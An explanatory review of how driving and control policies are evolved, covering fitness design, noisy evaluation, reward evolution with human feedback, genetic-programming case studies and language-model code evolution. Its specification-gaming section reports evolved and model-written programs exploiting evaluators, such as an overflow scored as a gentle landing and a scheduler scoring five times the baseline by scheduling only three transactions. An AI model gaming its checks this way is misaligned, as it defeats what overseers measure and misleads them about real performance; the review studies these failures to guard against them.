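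The engineers still have to pick one policy from the set, so they need to decide how to weigh crashes against progress. They can see how many more crashes come with each extra point of progress. A policy that keeps the car parked stays in the first front unless some moving candidate has no crashes, so the engineers may want to set a minimum for progress. With many objectives, nearly every candidate is undominated, so selection becomes weak. Two or three objectives are usually enough, such as harm, progress and program size.

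### Average or worst case

Suppose one policy scores 100 in nine scenarios and 10 in the tenth, while another scores 85 in all ten. The first has a higher average (91 against 85) but a lower worst score (10 against 85). The worst score often matters more in emergencies, because the tenth scenario may be one that involves a child.

A policy with a higher average reward can also be worse at the outcome people care about. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a program to land a simulated spacecraft and compared it with a neural network. The network had the higher average reward (214 against 144), but the program succeeded more often (70% against 60%). The search had used average reward over only 10 episodes, and with so few, one landing changes the success rate by 10 percentage points.

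Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, apply worst-case scoring to policies written by a language model, including policies for urban driving in the CARLA simulator. They run each policy 100 times in each environment and average the results. They then look for the mix of policies that does best in its worst environment:

maximise over p: minimum over j of Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the average result of policy i in environment j and pᵢ is the share of policy i in the mix. Averaging within each environment is sensible because the single worst run out of 100 may be mostly bad luck.

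A worst-case score is of little use when the tests include a scenario in which no policy can avoid a crash. If a child appears two metres in front of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, every candidate hits the child, so the score barely distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Engineers can instead score each result against the best that any known policy has achieved in that scenario. They can also average the worst tenth of the results, which still emphasises bad outcomes but depends less on any single scenario.

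### Lucky winners

Policy A crashes in 1% of runs, so it has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance of completing 30 runs without a crash. If it does, it outscores Policy B by 100 to 95, even if the penalty for a crash is 5 million points. A sensible fitness function can still select the wrong policy, because it can only penalise crashes that occur. Engineers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

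A larger population makes it more likely that a reckless policy will look safe by chance. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a crash. The chance that at least one such policy has a clean record is 35% among ten of them and 99% among a hundred. If these policies outscore all others when they don't crash, the search will then breed from one with a clean record.

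Counting near misses as well as crashes helps here. If A has ten near misses for every crash, its chance of having neither in 30 runs is about 3%, compared with a 74% chance of having no crashes.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the general effect. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, the best-scoring candidate's score exceeds its true quality on average by

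(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates (1.03 for 4 and 1.77 for 16). Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement errors one of 4. Then σ is 5 and h² is 0.36. The winner's score is too high by 3.3 points with 4 candidates and 5.7 with 16. Four times as many runs would halve the errors and reduce the 5.7 to 2.0.

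In this model the winner's true quality also rises with the number of candidates, so large populations are useful. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) finds that larger populations cope better with noise. But crashes are rare and carry large penalties, so policies' scores are far from normally distributed, and a bigger population can produce a worse winner, as with the reckless policy.

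Reusing the same tests can also inflate the fitness score. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. With 16 reused test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Engineers can fix this by testing survivors again on fresh scenarios. A policy like A has only a 22% chance of getting through five batches of 30 scenarios without a crash, and a 5% chance of getting through ten. If the simulator is deterministic, re-running the policy in the same scenarios will only repeat the first result. Within a generation, all candidates should face the same scenarios, so that none wins by drawing easy ones. To save computing time, engineers can test every candidate briefly and give only the leaders more runs.

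Theoretical results on re-evaluation are mixed. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) recomputes the current candidate's score in every iteration, which corrects an earlier lucky result. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) finds that this can do more harm than good, because a worse offspring may replace a good parent after one unlucky test. Both studies concern simple mathematical problems. For driving, it seems safest to add new runs to a candidate's record instead of replacing the old ones, so that one lucky or unlucky batch doesn't determine whether the candidate is kept.

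Fresh scenarios do not guarantee a better policy. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new items every generation, the final result did not improve. Either way, engineers should report the policy's score on a set of scenarios that the search never uses. They should also report how many searches they ran because, as *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) points out, the best result of several noisy runs rises with the number of runs.

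### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples from researchers' own work. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

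In another case, a system for repairing faulty programs had to fix one that sorted lists. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. A driving policy that never enters the junction could pass a badly written test in the same way.

In a third experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The two kinds always alternated, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and refusing, whatever the object was. Similarly, if the child in a driving scenario always runs out from the left, a policy may learn to swerve right without using the child's position.

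Simulated creatures have also exploited a coarse time step to sink into the ground, and the physics engine gave them free energy when it pushed them out. In a driving simulator, a coarse time step can hide collisions. At 30 metres per second, a car moves 6 metres in a 0.2-second step, which is more than the length of most cars. If the simulator checks for overlaps only once per step, the car could pass through a pedestrian without a collision being recorded.

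The problem also occurs when language models write the programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that models had evolved to schedule 300 transactions. The best one scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. Selection then spread the trick, and in the worst run the 69 best programs all used it. When the researchers re-ran the programs and counted only complete schedules, the advantage of that search method over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

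A simple check on the output would have caught this. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the evaluator did not check that a program's output was within the required size. Adding one line fixed the problem.

Other teams use AI to look for loopholes. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate AI agent reads each successful program and prevents the search from using suspected cheats as parents for new programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, reports that an AI critic caught common loopholes before the search began, but new ones still often appeared during it.

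### Evolving the reward function itself

Some researchers let a language model write the reward function and ask people to judge the resulting driving. The main example is *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024), which evolves the reward functions and uses reinforcement learning to train the driving policies.

GPT-4 first wrote 16 reward functions as short Python programs. Each was used to train a separate car in the AirSim simulator. Ten volunteers then watched pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips and chose the better driving in each pair. They also ticked boxes to show what was good and what needed work. GPT-4 used this feedback either to alter one part of a reward function or to combine parts of two, with equal probability.

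The fitness score was an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. Every reward function started at 1,500, and the expected result of A against B was

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

After each comparison, A's rating changed by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and the expected result E. A win over an equal opponent therefore added 16 points. The population was split into 13 groups with occasional migration between them. A new reward function survived if it scored at least its group's average.

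The search ran for seven generations. Each volunteer judged 20 pairs per generation, for 1,400 judgements in all. Training one generation took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so a full search took about two weeks. Hazra and colleagues ran only two full searches.

New volunteers then compared the best policies. Human driving scored an Elo rating of 1,586 and REvolve 1,575, which implies that viewers would prefer the human driver only about 52% of the time. Eureka, an earlier method that keeps only the best reward function in each generation, scored 1,499 with the same kind of human feedback. A policy trained on an expert's reward function scored 1,397.

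Cars trained on REvolve's best reward function drove less safely than a person in a new environment with heavier traffic. They lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the cars' vision sometimes missed oncoming traffic. Yet the researchers' hand-made fitness scale barely reflected the difference in performance: the cars scored 0.68 and the human 0.75.

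The same scale would be a bad choice for emergencies. It rewards speeds of roughly 8 to 11.5 metres per second and penalises anything below 2.5, so a car that stops for a child loses points. Human judges would not penalise that stop, but they see only short clips and will rarely see uncommon kinds of crash.

Later work tries to reduce the human effort and the amount of training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) generated ten reward functions per round for a racing game and trained cars on five of them. A model that interprets video compared the cars, and a person commented only on the winner. The model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

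With human comments, all ten final cars stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track, compared with three of ten without them. Ma and colleagues also tried to screen out poor reward functions before training by checking whether they agreed with earlier preferences. The check became reliable only after about 100 comparisons, but their searches collected at most 40.

Three studies from 2026 continue this line of work. *EvoNav* evolves rewards for robots moving among people, using three stages intended to avoid fully training a policy for every candidate reward. *R^2E* gives language models different specialised roles in writing rewards. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, GPT-5.2 revised a reward for steering through curves in CARLA. Its first revision improved some steering measures but reduced the car's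 overall progress, so the reward needed further changes.

### Penalties on program size

Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that does nothing useful, which makes them slow to run and hard to check. A common remedy is to subtract a small amount from the fitness score for each part of the program.

Penalizing a policy's size can remove code that matters. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per part, and a branch of 20 parts prevents a crash in 0.2% of runs. If a crash loses 500 points, the branch saves an average of 1 point per run but adds a penalty of 2, so the search will tend to delete it. Even with a much larger crash penalty, the situation the branch handles has only about a 6% chance of coming up in 30 runs, so in most generations the branch will look useless.

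It is safer to set a maximum program size, use size only to break ties between equally good programs, or treat size as a separate objective in NSGA-II. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends filtering out overly long programs, although it finds no inherent link between length and effectiveness. Engineers can also simplify the final program by hand and rerun all the tests.

### Checks before a long run

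*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and considers some of those impractical in complex traffic. The following checks draw partly on theirs and take at most a few days:

1. Score some simple hand-written policies, including one that stays parked, one that always brakes fully and one that ignores obstacles. If a competent basic driver does not beat all three, the function is wrong.
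2. Calculate how many kilometres per crash the function would accept before it preferred to leave the car parked.
3. Take a recorded run with a clear fault, such as a needless swerve, and edit out the fault. The edited version should score higher.
4. Score one policy on ten different batches of scenarios. If its scores vary by more than the gap between the leading candidates, each candidate needs more runs.
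5. Feed in impossible values, such as infinite braking force, and make the simulator crash on purpose. Both should count as failures.
6. Run the search for a few generations and watch videos of the winners. Then repeat their runs with a smaller time step or in another simulator, and investigate any score that changes sharply.

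## Evolving driving programs with genetic programming

A fitness function can only rank programs that the search can build. Engineers decide which programs are possible before the first generation, when they list the inputs, functions and actions that may appear in a program tree. If the list has no input for a motorcyclist behind the car, evolution cannot produce a program that brakes less sharply when one is close.

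### Inputs, functions and actions

In *GP-RARS*, Shichel and Sipper (2011) evolved drivers for the Robot Auto Racing Simulator, a game in which programs race each other. Each driver consisted of two expressions, one for the car's speed and one for its steering angle. The inputs included speed, sideways drift, the distance to each edge of the road, and the curve of the current and next stretches of track. The functions were basic arithmetic, absolute value, negation, tangent and two kinds of "if".

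Shichel and Sipper wrote two more inputs by hand: the distance the car could travel in its current direction before leaving the road, and the angle at which it would meet the edge. Calculating these takes loops and trigonometry that the search could not have built. The best driver's code repeatedly combines that distance with the car's speed to give the time until the car leaves the road, a ratio that nobody had supplied and that is much like the one in the two-second program. It is therefore sensible to hand-write the inputs that the search cannot build and let evolution combine them.

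Extra inputs enlarge the space of programs to search. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies the ways to fill a tree with eight input slots by 256. A program for the scene with the child would still need quite a few inputs: the gap and closing speed for each road user, the free space on either side, and an estimate of the road's friction.

The choice of functions also affects how a program drives. A formula built only from arithmetic usually responds smoothly but can't easily switch from braking to swerving. An "if" makes the switch easy but introduces sudden jumps, like the on-off braking of the two-second program. Engineers can also use whole controllers as building blocks. According to *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), an earlier method called PIRL produced driving programs that switch between several PID controllers,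 which are standard feedback formulas.

Most evolved programs have no memory. If the child disappears behind a parked car, the input disappears as well, and the program behaves as if the road were clear. One remedy is to supply past readings as inputs. Hein and colleagues did this for their simulated industrial plant, where 30 time steps of six variables made 180 inputs. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, gave each program a few internal variables instead. In simplified form, the program is

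rate of change of aᵢ = fᵢ(a, y, u)

u = g(a)

where a stands for the internal variables, y for the current readings and u for the action. The search evolves a separate tree for each f and for g. In control tasks with hidden variables or changing conditions, programs without memory fell short, while those with memory did about as well as a neural baseline. None of this was tested in traffic, but hidden road users pose the same kind of problem.

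### Type rules and safe division

Type rules specify which pieces of a program may go where. Without them, crossover could put the condition "gap < 15", which is either true or false, in a place that needs a brake force. Strongly typed genetic programming allows swaps only between matching types. *Evolving Driving Agent for Remote Control of Scaled Model of a Car* (Tanev, Joachimczak and colleagues, 2005) used it so that crossover could exchange the cornering speeds of two bends, or all the settings of two bends, but never a speed for an angle.

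Engineers could go further and forbid adding metres to seconds. This removes many senseless programs, but it can also remove good ones. In simplified form, the speed formula of Shichel and Sipper's best driver is

v = |AH × (1/V − 1) + 0.87 × NV²|

where AH is the distance to the edge of the road ahead, V is the car's speed and NV is its sideways drift. The formula combines a time, a distance and a squared speed, so a rule about units would have excluded it.

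Dividing by zero would normally halt the simulation, so division needs a special rule. Shichel and Sipper made division by zero return 0, an arbitrary value that keeps the program running. If the car is completely still, several divisions in the best driver's printed code return 0, and the code then sets the target speed to 0, so the car would never move again. Racing cars have no reason to stop, so selection did not penalise this fault, but a road car with the same fault would stop for the child and then be unable to start again.

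The two-second program has a similar problem. When the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, the ratio becomes 0, and the program brakes fully. It also brakes fully when the car ahead is pulling away, because the ratio is then negative. Type rules don't catch either fault, so engineers should test programs with zero and negative values for every input.

Limits on the output are easier to enforce. Sygkounas and colleagues used a language model to write driving policies as code. They required that the throttle be zero whenever the brake was on and that the car stop if readings were invalid. A tree-based system can apply the same limits to the evolved program's output.

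### Population size and the simulation budget

Shichel and Sipper chose their settings through a long series of trial runs, settling on a population of 250 programs and 255 generations. Smaller populations gave poor results, larger ones were not significantly better, and performance usually peaked between generations 150 and 200. Tournaments of more than four programs made the search settle too early on mediocre drivers, and tournaments of two made it slow, so they used three. They also copied 40% of each generation unchanged, far more than Hein and colleagues did, so these settings are not universal.

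The speed of the simulator often limits how many programs can be tested, as two studies described in more detail below show. *Evolving the Controller of Automated Steering of a Car in Slippery Road Conditions* (Alekseeva, Tanev and Shimohara, 2018) used a simulator that tested a steering formula in about one second. A run with 200 formulas and about 180 generations, or about 36,000 tests, took 10 hours. *Adaptive maneuver planning for autonomous vehicles using behavior tree on Apollo Platform* (Jamal and Panov, 2021) used a much more detailed simulator that needed 10 to 70 seconds per test. This limited the run to 20 programs and 50 generations. The settings imply about 3,000 tests, which took almost 48 hours.

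A population of 20 can hold little variety, and one lucky program can soon dominate it. If the detailed simulator is too slow, engineers can run most of the search in a cruder one and use the detailed one to check the best programs.

### Steering on rain, snow and ice

Alekseeva and colleagues provide the clearest example of genetic programming applied to emergency control. They wanted an automated car to keep control on a slippery road instead of handing over to a startled driver. They used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and a model of a 1,050-kilogram touring car with a 0.1-second steering delay.

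The car drove along a 300-metre track with a left and a right bend, each with a radius of 50 metres. Its speed was fixed at 85% of the critical speed, the highest at which the tyres can hold the bend. The critical speeds in the study match the usual formula

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is gravity and R is the radius. On ice, with μ = 0.3, this gives 12.1 metres per second, so the car drove at 10.3.

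The researchers compared three ways to set the steering angle δ. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller uses the car's distance e from the centre of the lane and the rate e′ at which that distance is changing:

δ = k₁e + k₂e′

A PID controller adds a third term, k₃∫e dt, which grows while the car remains off-centre. The third controller was an evolved formula with no fixed form, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its inputs were e, e′ and ∫e, the car's speed, the current steering angle, the sideways acceleration and its rate of change, the car's angle to the lane and its rate of change, and random constants.

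The fitness score added the area between the car's path and the lane centre to the car's average sideways speed, so lower scores were better. Two-way tournaments selected the parents, and the best four formulas passed unchanged to the next generation. The crossover rate was 90% and the mutation rate 5%. A run ended after 200 generations, or after 16 without improvement. The researchers ran the search 20 times for each road condition and reported the best formula.

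| Road (friction) | Speed, m/s | PD | PID | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (1.0) | 18.8 | 622 | 511 | 498 |
| Dry (0.8) | 16.8 | 636 | 526 | 545 |
| Rain (0.6) | 14.5 | 661 | 546 | 430 |
| Rain (0.5) | 13.3 | 687 | 584 | 373 |
| Snow (0.4) | 11.9 | 765 | 702 | 314 |
| Ice (0.3) | 10.3 | 1,693 | 1,212 | 374 |

The evolved formulas steered best on every slippery road, but the PID controller was slightly better on one of the dry roads. The article's text gives the PID score on ice as 1,532, not the 1,212 shown in the table, but the evolved formula's score is better than both. Scores from different rows are not comparable because the car drove more slowly on the slippery roads.

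The comparison gave evolution two advantages. The evolved formulas could use inputs that the other controllers lacked, such as sideways acceleration. They were also tuned far more. Alekseeva and colleagues tried 625 settings for each PD controller and 2,500 for each PID controller, while the 20 evolutionary runs used about 22,000 tests each, or about 440,000 in total.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *PD Steering Controller Utilizing the Predicted Position on Track for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), changed the PD controller so that it responded to where the car was about to be. The new controller scored 298 against the evolved formula's 373 on the road with friction 0.5, 383 against 374 at friction 0.3, and 408 against 381 at 0.1. With one change devised by a person, a formula that people can understand had roughly matched the evolved steering.

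The evolved formulas were too complicated for the researchers to explain. Alekseeva's doctoral thesis, *Developing an Autosteering of Road Motor Vehicles in Slippery Road Conditions*, describes tests of whether they worked on other surfaces. The most adaptable formula, evolved at friction 0.5, scored 431 at that friction, 483 at 0.6 and 571 at 0.3. It did worse than the specialist formulas but better than the PD controller on all three surfaces.

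All of these tests used the same track. Alekseeva points out that evolution could in principle produce a formula that encodes the route and barely reacts to conditions. Success on several surfaces makes this less likely, but a different track would be a more direct test. The task was also much simpler than a hazardous dilemma, because the road was empty and the formula controlled neither speed nor brakes.

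### An unexpected oscillation

The best formulas turned the steering wheel back and forth two to five times a second without making the car weave. In 2018 the researchers thought this was most likely a harmless by-product. The fitness score did not penalise steering reversals, so selection could not remove them.

Alekseeva, Tanev and Shimohara (2019) later changed their minds, arguing in *On the Emergence of Oscillations in the Evolved Autosteering of a Car* that the oscillation helps to control a sliding car. The thesis describes two experiments. In the first, Alekseeva added a penalty for each oscillation and ran the search 32 times at friction 0.5. The best steering score, excluding the penalty itself, worsened from 373 to 462 with the weakest penalty and to 770 with the strongest, which was worse than the PD controller's score.

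In the second experiment, Alekseeva added one artificial oscillation to a PD controller just as the car began to slide wide in a bend. The oscillation reduced the car's distance from the lane centre by 5 centimetres, or 8%. The proposed explanation is that the inner front wheel turns more sharply than the outer one, so when both tyres are sliding, the inner tyre brakes harder and helps pull the car into the bend.

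The evidence that oscillation helps is suggestive but weak. A penalty on reversals also discourages useful corrections, so a worse score under the penalty does not prove that the oscillation itself helped. Alekseeva chose the timing and size of the artificial oscillation by hand and reported the best result. In the thesis, an evolved formula changed steering direction 349 times and the PD controller 218 times, while the predictive controller steered just as well with only 98 changes.

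Alekseeva dismissed the possibility of a simulator fault because TORCS models the relevant forces, but nobody tested the effect on a real car. The car would need a steering motor fast enough to produce the oscillation, and its tyres would wear faster. At higher speeds, weight shifting to the outer tyre could reverse the benefit.

### Overtaking on Apollo

Jamal and Panov evolved a policy that chose manoeuvres and left steering and speed control to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. The policy was a behaviour tree, a readable tree of conditions and actions.

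The tree had three possible actions: keep lane, move left and move right. The researchers divided each neighbouring lane into three zones, each as long as the distance the car travels in three seconds. The conditions tested whether a zone was free or occupied, and which of six speed ranges the car or an obstacle was in. Two kinds of node joined these pieces. A sequence succeeds only if all its branches succeed, while a selector tries its branches until one succeeds. A simple tree reads:

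*if all three left zones are free, move left; otherwise, if all three right zones are free, move right; otherwise keep lane*

Each generation faced one random scenario on a three-lane, one-way road. A slow vehicle started 20 metres ahead of the car, with five others in the neighbouring lanes, and the car had to travel 200 metres. A tree's fitness was the time it saved compared with staying in lane, and any collision gave it a negative score. When a tree survived into the next generation, its new fitness was the average of its old fitness and its latest result.

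Jamal and Panov compared a random first generation with one that included the simple tree above. The table gives percentages of the 20 trees.

| Generation | Random start: succeeded | Random start: overtook | Seeded start: succeeded | Seeded start: overtook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |

"Succeeded" means that the car reached the goal without a collision, which it could do by staying behind the slow vehicle. The random population quickly learned to do this and then rarely did anything else, although Jamal and Panov report some successful overtaking over the full 50 generations. Starting from a hand-written tree was much more effective than starting from random ones.

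The results are weak evidence about the trees' safety. Because the scenario changed every generation, the share of trees that overtook partly depended on whether the traffic left room. The averaging halves the weight of a collision with each new scenario, so an old crash soon has almost no effect on a tree's score. The other vehicles never exceeded 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h), so three of the six speed ranges for obstacles never occurred. The study didn't compare the evolved trees with the simple tree or with Apollo's planner on a common set of scenarios.

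The same design would be inadequate for an emergency because the tree has no braking action. The design would need actions for braking and swerving, conditions that check for pedestrians and for vehicles behind the car, and a fitness function that distinguishes a scrape from a fatal crash.

### Performance on unseen tracks

Shichel and Sipper provide a better test of whether evolved drivers work on new tracks. They evolved their drivers on a simulated version of the Sepang circuit, which has sharp and gentle bends, U-turns and straights of various lengths. They then raced the two best drivers against 12 written by people, on 16 tracks from a 2004 tournament, and the evolved drivers came second and third.

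Variety in the training track seems to have been important. The best driver evolved on a simple track completed that track in 34.1 seconds, slightly faster than the best driver evolved on Sepang, which took 35.0. But it was much slower on two other tracks, taking 90.0 and 71.7 seconds to the Sepang driver's 49.3 and 36.5, and on Sepang itself it accumulated too much damage to finish a lap.

Changing the task also exposed problems. The Sepang drivers had trained on single laps, where slight damage did not matter. In longer races the damage accumulated, and they broke down before the finish. One of them still came first in three-lap races against other cars, although it had no information about where those cars were. Shichel and Sipper attribute this to a "brutal drive-through strategy", so a good racing result can come from behaviour that would be disastrous in traffic.

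### Program size and bloat

Experiments by Hein and colleagues show that some control problems can be solved with very little code. In the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the simplest policy, with a complexity of 1 on their scale, was to push in whatever direction the car was already moving, and it reached the top. Formulas with a complexity of 5 or more got there faster, with a median penalty of 41.8, compared with 41.0 for a neural network with a complexity of 1,581.

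On the simulated industrial plant, the network had a complexity of 43,617. As with the pole, it lost its lead on the true dynamics, where formulas of complexity 11 and above did better.

Before choosing a program, engineers can plot the best score at each program size to find where extra code stops improving it. They should also compare independent runs. In the pole-balancing task, ten runs produced formulas with the same inputs and very similar ratios between the constants, which suggests that the formulas reflect the problem rather than chance.

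Researchers call the build-up of useless code bloat. A common explanation is that such code protects the useful code around it, because crossover does no harm when it cuts a part that never runs. In the speed program of Shichel and Sipper's best driver, for example, the first "if" tests whether the absolute value of a ratio is positive. This is true whenever the car is moving along the road, so the other branch, which contains 27 of the program's 47 parts, almost never runs.

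Simplifying evolved code by hand can introduce mistakes. Shichel and Sipper's simplified speed formula follows from their printed code only if the minus function takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one they describe. A discrepancy like this is a good reason to rerun the tests on the simplified version.

Limiting tree depth is the usual way to keep trees from growing too large, but it may not be enough. Jamal and Panov limited their trees to a depth of six and set 30% of mutations to be deletions. The simple tree in the seeded run had 18 symbols, but by generation 30, 95% of the trees had more than 40. A behaviour tree can add branches side by side without becoming deeper, so it needs a limit on its total number of parts. De Vries and colleagues combine a depth limit with a penalty on size and simplify a small part of the population in every generation.

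### From the simulator to a real car

An evolved program can overfit to its simulator, just as it can overfit to a single track. The best evidence on how much performance carries over to a real vehicle comes from a radio-controlled 1:24 model of a Formula One car, which Tanev and colleagues tracked with an overhead camera. They wrote the control program by hand and used genetic programming to choose five settings for each bend: the speed on approach, the speed in the bend, where to lift off the throttle, when to brake and the angle of approach.

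The first obstacle was that the camera and controls took about 200 milliseconds to respond. The car could travel 40 centimetres in that time, and it kept hitting the fences. The researchers solved this by feeding the last 200 milliseconds of commands into a model of the car to estimate its current position. A real car at 14 metres per second would travel 2.8 metres during the same delay, so a simulator that leaves out such delays would give misleading results for an emergency.

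In simulation, the best lap time fell from 3.80 to 3.24 seconds on average over 50 runs. The researchers then transferred 20 of the best sets of settings to the real car, where the fastest averaged 3.46 seconds over four laps, about 7% slower than the simulated average. After eight more generations on the real car, the best average was 3.22 seconds.

The improvement did not fully last. In a later test of 80 laps, the car averaged 3.74 seconds, and even its fastest lap took 3.29. The earlier score of 3.22 came from only four laps, so it may have been partly luck, or conditions may have changed. The fastest of six human drivers averaged 3.54 seconds but was less consistent.

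For a full-size car, engineers can't repeat the last step in real emergencies, because poor candidates would hit people. They can vary the friction, delays, sensor errors and vehicle weight in the simulator so that a program can't depend on one exact value. They can then test the finished program on a closed track with soft targets.

Combining several programs is a riskier way to deal with sensor errors. Alekseeva suggests discarding outlying steering commands and averaging the rest. This may work for keeping a car in its lane, but if a child is ahead and half the programs swerve left and half right, the average command steers the car straight towards the child.

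### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to have evolved a complete emergency-driving program with genetic programming and tested it on a full-size car. Recent progress has been in the methods and in related traffic problems.

*GPLight+* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) evolved formulas that decide which traffic light should turn green. Earlier formulas could treat the same traffic conditions differently depending on the signal phase. The new method rates each turning movement with shared subtrees, so it treats the same conditions the same way in every phase. A driving program could rate escape routes to the left and right in a similar way, provided its inputs included oncoming traffic.

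A car can choose the right specialist formula only if it knows how slippery the road is. Tanev, Hasegawa and Tokiwai (2026) address this gap in the slippery-road work in *Evolving the Models of Friction Coefficients of Automobile Tires via Genetic Programming*. Their evolved models estimate the maximum friction during ordinary steady driving, with an error below 0.05 on wet, snowy and icy roads. On ice with a friction of 0.3, an overestimate of 0.05 would raise the speed chosen for the 50-metre bend from 10.3 to 11.1 metres per second, still below the critical speed of 12.1.

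Newer representations also make programs easier to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Cartesian genetic programming, which stores programs as graphs, produced small policies that were easy to interpret. But short programs have succeeded mostly on simple problems. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* notes that several modern methods for finding such policies focus on small grid worlds. Other researchers have replaced random trees and mutations with code written by language models, as Guo and colleagues did for their spacecraft lander, so the search can use programming patterns the model has already learned.

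## Evolving policy code with language models

Random mutation does not use information about why a program failed. If a car brakes too late on a wet road, the search may change the braking threshold, but it may just as easily change something irrelevant. A language model can read the program and a record of the crash, then write an edit meant to prevent the crash. The program can also be ordinary Python with loops and memory, so engineers no longer have to list every permitted function before the search starts.

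Evolving code with language models predates its use in driving. According to *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), researchers proposed language models as mutation operators in 2022, in a method called ELM, and FunSearch was later the first such search to beat the best human results on a mathematical problem. In control, researchers first used the approach to write reward functions, as in REvolve. Since 2025, they have also used it to write policies.

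### One cycle of the search

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop common to all these systems. It resembles genetic programming, except that a language model writes each new program from one or more parents.

Suppose the parent is the two-second program, which brakes fully when impact is less than two seconds away. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, built a system called MLES whose prompts for repairing a program have four parts: a description of the task, the parent's code with a short summary of its idea, evidence of how it behaved, and an instruction to find the weakness and fix it. Here the evidence would be that the car hit the obstacle at 6 metres per second on a wet road. A model that knows the formula for stopping distance might return:

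*if gap < closing speed² ÷ 9 + 2, brake at 1.0; otherwise brake at 0.0*

The 9 is twice the wet-road deceleration of 4.5, and the 2 is a margin in metres. At 20 metres per second, the car now starts braking 46 metres from a stationary obstacle and stops 2 metres short. Random mutation would need several changes to reach this formula, and the intermediate versions would probably score badly.

The simulator runs the new program, and a record of the program's failures goes into a later prompt. This program still has two of its parent's faults: it switches the brake on and off on a dry road, and it may brake for a vehicle that is pulling away.

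MLES keeps the 16 best programs and chooses parents by rank, strongly favouring the top few because each new program requires a request to the language model.

Detailed feedback seems to help. For their spacecraft lander, Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o, with about 45 requests each. The first showed the model a series of programs ordered from worse to better. The second used separate instructions for exploring, combining and adjusting programs. The third added statistics from the test runs, a description of the failures and hints about the task. The average rewards were 9, 6 and 67, respectively. But five runs of the same method differed widely, and the hints gave the third method human knowledge that the others lacked.

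A longer search of about 200 requests produced the program that landed more often than the neural network but had a lower average reward. Guo and colleagues explain that such programs tend either to succeed clearly or to fail completely, while the network performs more evenly. In an emergency, a complete failure could mean hitting someone at full speed, so the landing rate alone would not be enough to judge which policy is safer.

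### Pictures as feedback in a racing game

Hu, Tong and colleagues tested MLES on Car Racing, a public benchmark in which a program receives a small overhead image of the car and track and controls the steering, throttle and brake. The car is alone on the track, and its score is the percentage of the track it covers.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, with a limit of 2,000 requests. After each run, software drew the car's path on a map and marked at regular intervals what the car could see. Marks close together meant the car was moving slowly. The model had to describe and analyse this picture before revising the code.

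The table gives average scores over five runs. Every method had the same budget of 8,000 simulated runs. DQN and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that train neural networks.

| Method | Four training tracks | Ten test tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| DQN | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Evolution without pictures | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Evolution with pictures (MLES) | 98.1 | 96.4 |

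MLES did about as well as PPO, leading by only 1.9 points on the test tracks. The comparison slightly favoured MLES, because it selected programs by the score in the table, while PPO learned from the game's own reward, which also penalises slow driving.

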